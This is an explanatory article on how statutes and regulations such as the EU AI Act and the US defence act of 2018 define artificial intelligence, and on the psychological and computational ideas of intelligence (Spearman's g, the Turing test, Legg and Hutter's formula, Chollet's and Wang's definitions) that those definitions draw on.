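# Legal definitions of artificial intelligence and the ideas of intelligence behind them

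## What a legal definition of AI does and how it can fail

A legal definition of artificial intelligence (AI) is the passage in a statute, regulation or international agreement that determines which computer systems it treats as AI. Researchers have used the term since 1955, but the US Congress first defined it in law in 2018, in that year's defence act. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a non-binding definition in 2019 and revised it in 2023. The European Union used nearly the same words in its AI Act of 2024. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook for people who draft laws, traces how American legislators copied the older definitions, sometimes in full, into bills with quite different aims.

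Drafters cannot borrow the scientific definition of AI, because scientists have never agreed on one. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists a dozen definitions by scientists, lawyers and governments. The systems called AI have little in common from a regulator's point of view. Some play games, while others write text or diagnose eye disease. The meaning of the term also changes over time. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined it, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more".

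### From system to penalty

A law's scope definition determines which systems the law covers. Other clauses determine who owes the law's duties, in which territory and from what date. Further provisions then sort the covered systems into categories, which may or may not carry duties, and breaching a duty brings a penalty.

Three pieces of software that a hiring firm might use can illustrate how the AI Act applies. A spreadsheet sorts the applicants by exam mark. A spam filter, trained on emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, screens the firm's inbox. A third program, trained on the firm's past hiring decisions, ranks the applicants.

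The spreadsheet does not meet the definition. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat ordinary sorting and filtering as basic data processing, which the Act does not cover. The spam filter does meet the definition, and the Commission uses one as an example of an AI system, but it belongs to none of the categories that carry duties. The ranking program meets the definition and does carry duties. The Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, so the developer has to manage the program's risks and design it so that people can oversee it. Breaching such duties can lead to heavy fines or even a ban, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026).

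The Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems, like the spam filter, to carry no duties under the Act. So the definition matters most for software like the spreadsheet, whose use would put it in a regulated category if it counted as AI. Cavello and colleagues' handbook makes a similar point about laws in general: companion terms such as "deployer" or "consequential decision" often matter more than the definition of AI in determining who has which duties.

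Small changes in a definition's wording can determine whether a law covers a whole class of products. The OECD's 2019 definition covered systems that "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions". An image generator, which turns a typed description into a picture, does none of these in the ordinary sense of the words, and O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, read the definition as arguably excluding such systems. The EU's drafters adopted the list and added "content", which clearly covers image generators.

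People can disagree about how much the extra word changed. Nathan Walker, a contributor to the handbook, thinks the older wording can cover generative systems because they use prediction to generate their output. The Commission also accepts that content can be described, in technical terms, as a sequence of predictions or decisions. But without the extra word, no one could have relied on that reading until a court had accepted it.

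### Too wide, too narrow, and for what purpose

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers systems that there is no reason to regulate, given the law's purpose. For example, a safety law that covered every program able to achieve goals would include chess programs, which endanger nobody. A definition is under-inclusive when it leaves out systems that there is reason to regulate, given that purpose. Schuett gives the example, originally from the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, of a definition that covers only systems that achieve their goals. This would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, even though that flaw makes the car dangerous and gives regulators reason to cover it.

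Both faults depend on the law's purpose, so the same definition can suit one law and fail in another. For example, there is good reason to count the chess program as AI in a statute that funds AI research.

Congress wrote the American definition of 2018 into law for purposes of that sort. It gave the Department of Defense five alternative formulations, and a system that meets any one of them is AI. Mark Dalton, who analyses the text in the handbook, writes that the department gained a common vocabulary across a vast bureaucracy, a basis for a senior official to oversee AI, and a way to track and justify AI spending. A broad definition is useful for those purposes. If it covers some ordinary automation, the harm is a mislabelled budget line or what Dalton calls "AI washing", presenting conventional software as AI to win money or prestige. An official who is unsure whether a system counts as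 AI can ask a superior.

Mistakes about what counts as AI matter more once legal duties depend on the definition, because they either make a firm pay for compliance it should not owe or leave someone without protection. The firm also has to work out in advance, from the text, whether the definition applies, and may face a penalty if it gets this wrong. Dalton judges that reusing the defence definition in regulation, which needs more precision, has "proven problematic".

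The White House budget office (OMB) still relied on the 2018 definition in its April 2025 memorandum to federal agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, even though, as Walker points out, Congress had since passed a newer one for the whole government. The National Law Review reports that agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year and stop any "high-impact" use that falls short of the memorandum's minimum requirements. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) ties the high-impact label to potential effects on people's rights or safety, so trivial software is spared these requirements. But the inventory is not limited to high-impact uses, so the broad 2018 wording gives agencies more to list.

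The OECD's definition was also first written for a limited purpose, which the OECD (2024) describes as settling what counts as an AI system "for purposes of the recommendation". That recommendation is not legally binding, but the EU and Colorado have since imposed legal duties using nearly the same definition.

### Four more requirements, and why they conflict

A good fit, neither too wide nor too narrow, accounts for two of the six requirements that Schuett distils from EU and US law. The rule against over-inclusiveness comes from the principle of proportionality, which forbids the EU to do more than its aims require. The rule against under-inclusiveness comes from the plain idea that a regulation should achieve its objective. The other four concern the people who have to apply the text, now and later:

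- **Precision:** it is possible to tell clearly whether a particular system falls under the definition.
- **Understandability:** the wording stays close enough to ordinary language that people without expert knowledge can, at least in principle, apply it.
- **Practicability:** a court or a company can check every element with little effort, using information it typically has.
- **Flexibility:** the wording can accommodate technical progress.

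Higher law requires a legal definition to be precise and understandable. The EU's principle of legal certainty entitles people to know exactly what the law obliges them to do. Under the American vagueness doctrine, a statute violates due process if people of common intelligence have to guess at its meaning. Schuett derives the last two requirements only from good legislative practice, so a law that neglects them may be bad but still valid.

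Existing definitions of AI did poorly against this list. Schuett found them highly over-inclusive and vague, and some under-inclusive as well. They clearly met only the requirement of flexibility, since some were decades old and still usable. Schuett concedes that the grading is subjective, and it covers the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, not the final text.

Those grades are roughly what one would expect, because a definition that meets one requirement tends to do worse on another. Suppose a law covered only reinforcement learning, a technique in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Engineers know whether they have used it, so the law would be easy to apply, but it would become useless once they switched to another method. A broader description of the technique would last longer but, as Schuett notes, be less precise.

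The EU wanted a definition that was clear but flexible enough for rapid technical change. The Commission's guidelines show how flexibility can reduce clarity. They give no exhaustive list of what is in or out, and they warn against applying the definition mechanically because each system needs its own assessment. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, titled its response to the February 2025 version *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

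A definition can also be too narrow or too broad. After the pandemic led to the cancellation of school exams in 2020, British regulators used an algorithm to derive pupils' grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. O'Shaughnessy points out that it relied on decades-old statistical methods, yet raised the same worries about bias as far more complex systems do, and senior officials resigned over it. A definition limited to complex modern systems would have missed this algorithm, while one broad enough to include it would also cover many harmless uses of statistics. O'Shaughnessy would accept that and start with a broad definition, narrowing it when enforcement requires it or when the target is a harm peculiar to complex systems. Schuett would not accept it, and would rather have legislators name the risks they want to reduce than define AI at all.

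Plain words help lay readers, but they are often vague. Most people feel they know what "intelligence" means until they have to say whether a given program has it. A more concrete test may be impractical for those who must apply it. For example, a machine passes the Turing test if an examiner who exchanges written messages with it cannot tell it from a person, but no court could run that test for every disputed product.

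Schuett gives two answers to the objection that statutes are full of imprecise words and courts cope with them. First, vagueness comes in degrees, and "AI" is a very vague term. Second, a legislature that leaves the definition to judges changes who must solve the problem but doesn't make it easier. Some scholars think judges are better placed to work out a definition case by case. Schuett treats this as a matter of legal tradition and leaves it open.

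### Who settles a disputed definition

The European Commission states in its guidelines that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg can interpret the AI Act with authority. A national court that is unsure what an EU law means can refer the question to the Court of Justice and decide the case once it has the answer. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) identifies two such references, both from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria, as the first, to Smith's knowledge, to invoke the Act's substantive provisions.

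One case began when a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid phone bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer replied that the company's automatic method of calculating fees fell under Article 86 of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The Bulgarian court sent seventeen questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) sets out in full. None of them is about whether the billing software is an AI system. If it only applies a tariff that people wrote, it probably is not, and the customer's argument from the Act fails.

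The other case bears more directly on the definition. In a dispute between two insurers, an expert witness used software that, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026), simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The Bulgarian court asks whether such a program is a "high-risk AI system". EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, treats this as a question of category, because the Act covers AI that assists a judicial authority and an expert witness is not one. Yet the Bulgarian court describes the program loosely, as software that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". Plenty of software generates automated outcomes without being AI under the Act, so the Court of Justice may have to consider the definition too, though it may also avoid doing so. Both references invoke Article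 86, and Smith thinks neither can succeed on it for now.

American courts also have the final say on what a statute means, and since 2024 they have owed less deference to government agencies. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, under which a court sometimes had to accept an agency's "permissible" reading of a statute even when the court itself read it differently. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges must now use their own independent judgment on whether an agency has acted within its authority, and may not defer to the agency simply because a statute is ambiguous. If Congress regulates "autonomous" systems and leaves the word vague, an agency's interpretation may persuade a judge but is not binding.

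The ruling is about ambiguity, so Congress can still write into a statute that an agency shall define a term or update a threshold. A court would then ask whether the agency had kept within that grant. Nicholas Garcia therefore goes too far when he concludes, in the introduction to the handbook, that Congress can no longer leave AI definitions to the agencies. The ruling also rests on a federal statute, the Administrative Procedure Act, so it does not govern how state courts read the AI laws of Colorado or California. American judges have had little occasion so far to interpret these AI definitions. Dalton reports no significant judicial interpretation of the 2018 definition, the oldest of them.

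What a judge has to interpret depends on the criterion the drafters used to define AI. That criterion may be likeness to human thought or behaviour, the way a system infers outputs from inputs, a tool's part in decisions about people, or the amount of computation used to train a model. Some recent texts use "general" or "super" intelligence instead.

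## What psychologists and engineers mean by intelligence

Several of these criteria rest on an idea of intelligence from psychology or computer science, and a statute that borrows such an idea also takes on its problems. The ideas differ so much that some definitions make IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a model case of machine intelligence, while others rank it below a program that a student could write in an afternoon. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It searched through huge numbers of possible moves and scored the resulting positions, largely by criteria that its engineers had supplied.

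### What mental tests measure

Psychology's most influential idea of intelligence began as a pattern in children's test results. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman tested how finely pupils at a village school could tell sensations apart in three senses, and compared the results with three people's gradings of the pupils' cleverness. A correlation of 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated, and 1 means they match perfectly. All nine of Spearman's correlations were positive, with an average of 0.38. If cleverness had nothing to do with sharp senses, about half should have been negative. At a second school, the pupils with the finest ear for pitch also tended to do best in classics, French, English and mathematics.

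Spearman argued that the true link was much stronger, because imprecise measurement lowers the observed correlation. He corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of two others, each between repeated measurements of one trait. To demonstrate the correction, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of marks on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, while the man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. The corrected correlation is 0.52 ÷ √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1, which is correct because both had aimed at the same marks.

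For the village school, the corrected correlation was slightly more than 1, the maximum possible for a true correlation. Spearman averaged this with two other estimates, got 1.00, and concluded that all such tests are estimates of "one great common Intellective Function". This was a bold conclusion to draw from rough gradings at two schools, but the pattern of positive correlations has lasted. Psychologists call the statistical factor that summarises it the general factor, or *g*. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports a wide consensus that *g* is at the top of a hierarchy of abilities.

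The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, calls the dominant account of human abilities, has three levels: *g* at the top, broad abilities in the middle, and skills at particular tasks at the bottom. Raymond Cattell also distinguished fluid intelligence, a flexible capacity to deal with new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up. (A 2025 test of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, uses this hierarchy as its template.)

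Deep Blue's skill at chess belongs on the bottom level of the hierarchy. In a person, great skill at chess is a reason to expect other abilities too. As Chollet explains, nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. Deep Blue's engineers built the skill in, so its chess is not evidence of any higher-level ability. It is also unclear what *g* would mean for a single machine, since *g* summarises how scores vary across a population of people.

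In 1994 the psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted a statement on intelligence that 52 experts signed. It describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas and learning from experience (quoted in Legg and Hutter, *Universal Intelligence*, 2007). A court could not clearly determine from this list whether Deep Blue was intelligent, because the machine planned and solved problems only in chess, and the statement doesn't specify how many of the abilities are enough.

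The statement appeared in *The Wall Street Journal* in defence of *The Bell Curve*, a book that suggested that average IQ differences between racial groups may be partly genetic. Mainstream science now considers that view discredited. The definition doesn't depend on it, but a legislature would have good reason to take its wording from another source.

Other psychologists doubt that intelligence is a single general ability. Howard Gardner counts seven separate intelligences, including musical, spatial and interpersonal ones. Robert Sternberg first divided intelligence into analytical, creative and practical parts, and later defined it as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life within one's own culture. Deep Blue might have a little logical-mathematical intelligence under Gardner's theory, but it has none under Sternberg's later definition because it has no life and wants nothing. Legg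 and Hutter were unsure in 2007 how much lasting influence Gardner would have among professionals, and reported that even Sternberg considered the three-part theory outdated. The hierarchy is compatible with some of this dissent, since a person can have a high *g* and an unusual gift for music.

Chollet recalls a 1986 survey by Sternberg and Douglas Detterman in which two dozen prominent psychologists all gave somewhat different definitions of intelligence. Psychologists disagree less about measurement. According to Legg and Hutter, standard intelligence tests all measure roughly the same thing when used properly, and the scores predict academic performance well. A drafter might therefore want to rely on the tests instead of writing a definition, much as the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure.

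Intelligence tests go wrong with machines because they depend on assumptions that hold only for people. Test designers assume that candidates have not practised the tasks, and that no candidate's mind consists only of tricks for answering IQ questions. A programmer can build a machine that violates both assumptions. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program, ANALOGY, that solved geometric puzzles of the type found in intelligence tests. Chollet says that the developers of such programs have solved the problems, and the machine has only carried out their solution. Legg and Hutter point out that a collection of such tricks might earn a respectable IQ but be nearly useless for anything else. An IQ score also ranks a person relative to other people, with the average set at 100. It is hard to say which group a machine should be compared with, and if the group were other machines, next year's machines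 would shift the average.

A statute that relied on IQ tests could therefore cover a harmless puzzle-solver and miss Deep Blue, which couldn't sit the test at all.

### Likeness to people

The British mathematician Alan Turing declined to define intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), he thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by surveying how people use the word "think", and replaced the question with the conversation game now known as the Turing test. Deep Blue would fail the test because it cannot hold a conversation, while a chatbot that talks convincingly but plays chess badly might pass.

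Legg and Hutter collect the main objections to the Turing test. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle argued that a machine could pass without any real intelligence, for example by looking up its replies in an unimaginably large table. The same objection applies to any test based only on outward behaviour, including most tests that people take. A more common complaint is that an intelligent machine could fail, because the test measures humanness. To pass, a machine has to fake typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic. Results also depend on the judges. In one contest, a judge decided that a human participant was a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

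The dependence on judges would be a problem in a law, because one panel could count a product as AI and another could decide it was not. A firm could also escape regulation by making its chatbot sound slightly more mechanical, without making it any safer.

The research proposal that introduced the term "artificial intelligence" also took people as its model. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, conjectured that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted ten men to spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems "now reserved for humans". They listed seven topics, from neural networks to the role of randomness in creative thinking, but did not define intelligence.

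In 1968, Marvin Minsky described AI as the science of making machines perform "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". Taken literally, this description is far too broad. It covers Deep Blue, but it also covers a pocket calculator, because long division takes some intelligence in a person. Legg and Hutter note that people once regarded feats of memory and arithmetic as hallmarks of intelligence, and that such feats are trivial for a machine.

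In everyday speech people avoid that result by no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. McCarthy complained about this "AI effect". The computer scientist Donald Michie made it part of the definition in 1971, when he said the term covers whatever problems people "do not yet know how to solve properly by computer". *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) quotes his remark. If a court interpreted a statute that way, the law could stop covering a product because it had started to work well, probably while it was affecting more and more people.

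Many AI researchers regard the AI effect as unfair because critics keep changing the standard. Chollet thinks the critics have a point. He argues that the intelligence behind Deep Blue was that of the people who built it, and that observers confused this intelligence with the program it produced. If he is right, no single task can show that a machine is intelligent, and a drafter can't define machine intelligence by listing tasks.

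### Rational action, and a formula for it

The standard way to sort these ideas comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They classified the definitions in eight other textbooks by whether they concern thinking or acting, and by whether the standard is human performance or ideal rationality. The table follows Krafft and colleagues' summary of this classification and adds how Deep Blue fares in each cell.

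| | Like a human | Rationally |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | The system processes information in ways modelled on human thought. Deep Blue does not qualify: a person considers a few promising moves, while it searched through vast numbers. | The system follows idealised rules of inference, such as logic or statistics. Deep Blue arguably qualifies, since it compared positions systematically. |
| **Acting** | The system does what people do, by whatever means. Deep Blue qualifies, at chess only. | The system acts effectively towards a specified goal, even in unfamiliar ways. Deep Blue qualifies: its moves served the goal of winning. |

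Russell and Norvig prefer to define AI in terms of rational action. Rapaport (2001), in a collection of definitions of AI, quotes their description of the field as the study of "rational-agent design". A rational agent is a system that acts to achieve its goals as well as it can, given what it perceives. This definition has some appeal for lawyers because they can apply it without examining how a machine works internally or comparing it with a person. But a thermostat also acts on what it perceives to achieve a goal, so the drafter still has to say how much rational action is enough.

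Legg and Hutter tried to answer that with mathematics. From a large collection of definitions they distilled a single sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **π** (pi) is the agent. It can be anything that chooses its next action from the history of what it has observed, done and received so far, including a person pressing keys.
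- **μ** (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- **E** is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it.
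- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight that the environment gets. Every additional bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth.
- **Σ** (sigma) means that one adds up the weighted results for all the environments.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of their example environments, someone tosses two coins, and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, a better agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

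The weights favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests also depend on this principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula produces the same four numbers and then 58. An agent that assumes simple patterns first will do well in the environments with the most weight.

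Deep Blue scores very low on universal intelligence. Its V is high for chess, but chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and the machine fails in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a basic learning program that keeps a table of which action has brought reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one. That program would lose every chess game to Deep Blue, but it scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

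No court could use the formula, because K is not computable. There is no general method for finding the shortest program that describes something. Legg and Hutter accept this, but insist that a definition is different from a practical test. Testing an agent on a sample of environments could approximate the total, but Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test is not straightforward. A company that knew the sample could also prepare its product for those environments, as programmers have done with IQ tests.

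Even if K could be calculated exactly, it would depend on the programming language used to write the shortest program, and changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly capable agents, but they had found no elegant way to remove the dependence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. Legg and Hutter also don't know how well a human would score, so a statute could not set its threshold at the human level.

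A drafter could drop the mathematics and keep the sentence, but the definition would then depend on what counts as "a wide range". It is unclear, for example, whether all board games together would qualify. The AI researcher Pei Wang raises a difficulty for any threshold of this sort in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Wang points out that we may be able to say that one system is more intelligent than another without being able to give either a number, because some pairs may not be comparable or there may be no natural unit.

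### Learning and adapting

Chollet himself defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data, so skill alone shows little about its intelligence. If two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after a hundred practice games and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. Deep Blue also has hardly any intelligence by this measure, since it could not learn even a simple new game.

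Chollet ranks systems by how well they generalise, meaning how well they handle situations that differ from earlier ones. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible game is at the bottom, because no situation is new to it. Systems that can handle new examples of a familiar task come next, such as an image classifier that recognises cats in new photographs. A robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would generalise broadly. People are at the top, because they can deal with tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have met.

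Chollet designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to measure this ability. The puzzles assume only the kind of knowledge that people have from birth or soon after. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts more broadly that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

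To apply Chollet's definition, a regulator would need to know how much knowledge the developers had built into a system and how much experience the system had needed. The developers may know this roughly, but a customer or a judge usually will not, so the definition does badly on practicability.

Wang (2019) reaches a similar view in a different way in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*. Wang first argues that a good working definition should stay close to ordinary usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. A legislator might want all of these except the fruitful research. Wang then defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Deep Blue had limited time for each move, but it did not adapt, so it is not intelligent by this definition either.

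Legg and Hutter object to including limited resources in the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, as people do when they judge animals and human experts. Deep Blue would then rate slightly higher. Rapaport (2020) complains in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that Wang has defined only intelligence, not AI.

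The more serious problem for lawmakers is that Wang's definition excludes systems that no longer adapt. A bank might train a model on past loans, then use it unchanged for years to reject applicants. The model would have no intelligence under Wang's definition, but the rejected applicants may need legal protection just as much as those rejected by a model that still adapts.

### What researchers and policy documents prefer

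In a technical report, Wang calls the field's working definitions "not equivalent and even incompatible". Krafft and colleagues checked whether most experts nevertheless favour one of them. They surveyed AI researchers in May and July 2019, mostly through mailing lists, and compared the answers with 40 policy documents on AI from 2017 to 2019. They sorted the definitions using Russell and Norvig's categories.

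The first survey asked 98 researchers whether six particular technologies were AI. They largely agreed, with one exception:

| Technology | Share who called it AI |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Licence-plate readers | 80% |
| Software that matches a suspect's picture to police photographs | 74% |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
| Infrared cameras | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

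Defining AI was harder, and only 18 of the 98 respondents wrote a definition of their own. Of those definitions, 72% emphasised rational thought or action. Two coders sorting the definitions at first agreed on only 56% of the cases. The second survey therefore offered 86 researchers four ready-made definitions, one for each cell of the table, and 65% chose one of the two rational ones. In the policy documents, 57% of the definitions compared AI to human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

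As a cruder check, Krafft and colleagues counted definitions containing the word "human", which appeared in 28% of the researchers' definitions and 62% of those in the policy documents. The gap is probably real, since several methods found a difference in the same direction, but its size is uncertain because the numbers are small. The division between researchers and officials also has exceptions. The second survey's example of a rational-action definition came from the European Commission, and its example of a human-behaviour definition came from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute.

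Older evidence is consistent with the result for researchers. In 2003 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney classified 996 works cited in Russell and Norvig's textbook and placed 987 of them in the rational half. But Russell and Norvig favour rational agents, so their bibliography is likely to lean that way.

Krafft and colleagues worried that defining AI by its likeness to humans suits hypothetical future machines, and so distracts lawmakers from technology already in use. Such definitions now easily cover chatbots, which converse and reason, but the worry still applies to licence-plate readers. Most of the researchers counted these as AI, whereas city employees in an earlier study by some of the same authors did not. An official who thinks of AI as human-like may never ask whether an AI law applies to a licence-plate reader.

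A newer survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), asked about intelligence itself. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 303 researchers, most of them academics, chose criteria for intelligence from a list of ten. Generalisation came first with 86%, followed by adaptability and reasoning with 83% each. Only 55% chose achieving goals, which is central to the idea of a rational agent, and 23% chose having a body.

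These preferences are closer to Chollet and Wang than to Russell and Norvig, and they varied little between research fields. But this agreement is weak, because two people can both choose "reasoning" and mean different things by it. Another 86 people left the survey unfinished, many of them after the questions about themselves. Højer and colleagues suspect that even researchers interested enough to volunteer find it hard to say what they mean by intelligence. Samuel (2026), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence!*, still finds common definitions lacking and is collecting new ones from more than a hundred scholars and practitioners.

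Højer and colleagues also asked whether current systems built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, were intelligent. Only 29% of the researchers agreed. The answers predate nearly two years of rapid progress, and the share might well be higher today. But a law passed at the time that covered only systems most experts considered intelligent would have left out ChatGPT.

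## Definitions by likeness to humans: the US defence act of 2018 and South Korea's AI Basic Act

The first definition of AI that Congress enacted, section 238(g) of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019, relies heavily on resemblance to people. The act became law in August 2018. South Korea uses the same criterion in its AI Basic Act, which has applied to companies since January 2026.

Most of the defence act's definition had already appeared, in very similar words, in the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, a US Senate bill to create an advisory committee on AI. The bill gave passing the Turing test as an example of acting like a human. It also included a sliding scale, under which "the more human-like the system within the context of its tasks", the more it counted as using AI. Congress never passed the bill. The defence act left out the Turing test, which officials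 could not have run, and the scale, which was the only part that treated likeness to humans as a matter of degree.

Congress seems to have regarded its definition as provisional. The same section required the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition of AI by 13 August 2019. Three months after that deadline, the US government still had no official definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019).

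### Five clauses and the ideas behind them

Each of the five alternative clauses in section 238(g) draws on a different idea of intelligence.

| Clause | What it covers | Idea of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systems that perform tasks in "varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or that learn from experience and improve with data | Independence from people, or learning |
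| 2 | Systems that solve tasks "requiring human-like" mental abilities (perception, cognition, planning or learning), communication or physical action | Minsky's: a task shows intelligence if a person would need intelligence for it |
| 3 | Systems "designed to think or act like a human", including cognitive architectures (programs modelled on the overall organisation of the mind) and neural networks | Likeness to people, in thought or behaviour |
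| 4 | Techniques, including machine learning, "designed to approximate a cognitive task" | Imitation of particular mental skills |
| 5 | Systems "designed to act rationally", including software agents and robots that achieve goals | Russell and Norvig's rational agent |

Two simple examples, an ordinary thermostat and an online shop's recommender, show how broadly these clauses apply. The thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets colder than a set temperature. The recommender counts which products customers have bought together and suggests those most often bought with whatever is in the basket.

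Read literally, clause 1 makes the thermostat AI, because it adjusts to changing weather and open windows with nobody watching. A lawyer could reply that the occupant oversees it by choosing the temperature. Whether that is "significant human oversight" is unclear, because the statute does not define the phrase. It could mean that a person approves every output, or only that someone can switch the system off. If it means approving every output, a program that proposes military targets for an officer to confirm is not AI under this part of the clause, but the thermostat is. The recommender could also qualify under the part about learning from experience, because its suggestions improve as it collects more purchases, which is arguably a form of learning.

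The word "requiring" in clause 2 is ambiguous. It could mean that a person would need human-like abilities to do the task. The clause would then cover the thermostat, since a person tending a stove has to feel the cold and decide when to add wood. It could also mean that nothing could do the task without such abilities. Any task that a machine does in an unhuman way would then fall outside the clause, which would cover almost nothing. This second reading would write the AI effect into law. A court would presumably look for a reading between the two, but the text gives little guidance.

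Neither device falls under clause 3, since nobody designed them to think or act like a person. The clause is harder to apply to a neural network that reads postcodes on parcels. Its developers wanted to sort parcels, not to imitate a postal worker's mind, yet the clause names neural networks. If every neural network counts, this part of the clause is a list of techniques; otherwise, whether a network counts depends on what its developers intended.

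Clause 4 is the vaguest. Remembering, counting and spelling are cognitive tasks, so a spell-checker may qualify, and so may the recommender, which estimates what a customer would like. In Cavello and colleagues' handbook, Mark Dalton thinks the clause could arguably include basic statistical models and rule-based systems, and asks how close an approximation has to be. The thermostat is excluded only if comparing two temperatures is too simple to count as a cognitive task, and the clause sets no minimum level of complexity.

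The thermostat may also qualify under clause 5, because it acts on what it perceives to achieve a goal. But the clause describes its agents and robots as using perception, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, decision making "and acting". If a system needs all seven, neither device qualifies, and nor do many industrial robots. The thermostat may still qualify if the list only gives examples of what rational action involves.

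Stanford Law School's *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy* (2019) tried to match the clauses to levels in a taxonomy of AI, but clause 1 alone spanned levels B to D. Other countries have done no better. Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025) analysed a hundred official definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions under which a sundial would count as AI, and another third did not define AI at all.

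### What happened when others reused the text

These gaps did little harm in the Department of Defense, which used the definition mainly to organise and fund work on AI and so did not have to decide whether simple devices such as thermostats counted. The act gave the department a year to appoint a senior official to coordinate that work, according to Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018).

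The US Congress used the definition again in a 2022 law on AI training for federal purchasing staff. Its vagueness does little harm there either, since the worst outcome is probably a slightly unfocused course.

It costs more in the budget office's memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, which attaches real requirements to federal agencies' use of AI. OMB kept the statutory words but added four points to guide their interpretation:

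- The definition includes machine learning, reinforcement learning and generative AI, among other fields.
- It excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and systems that learn only by repeating an observed practice exactly.
- No system is too simple to count.
- Systems count whether or not they are autonomous, and whether or not people oversee them.

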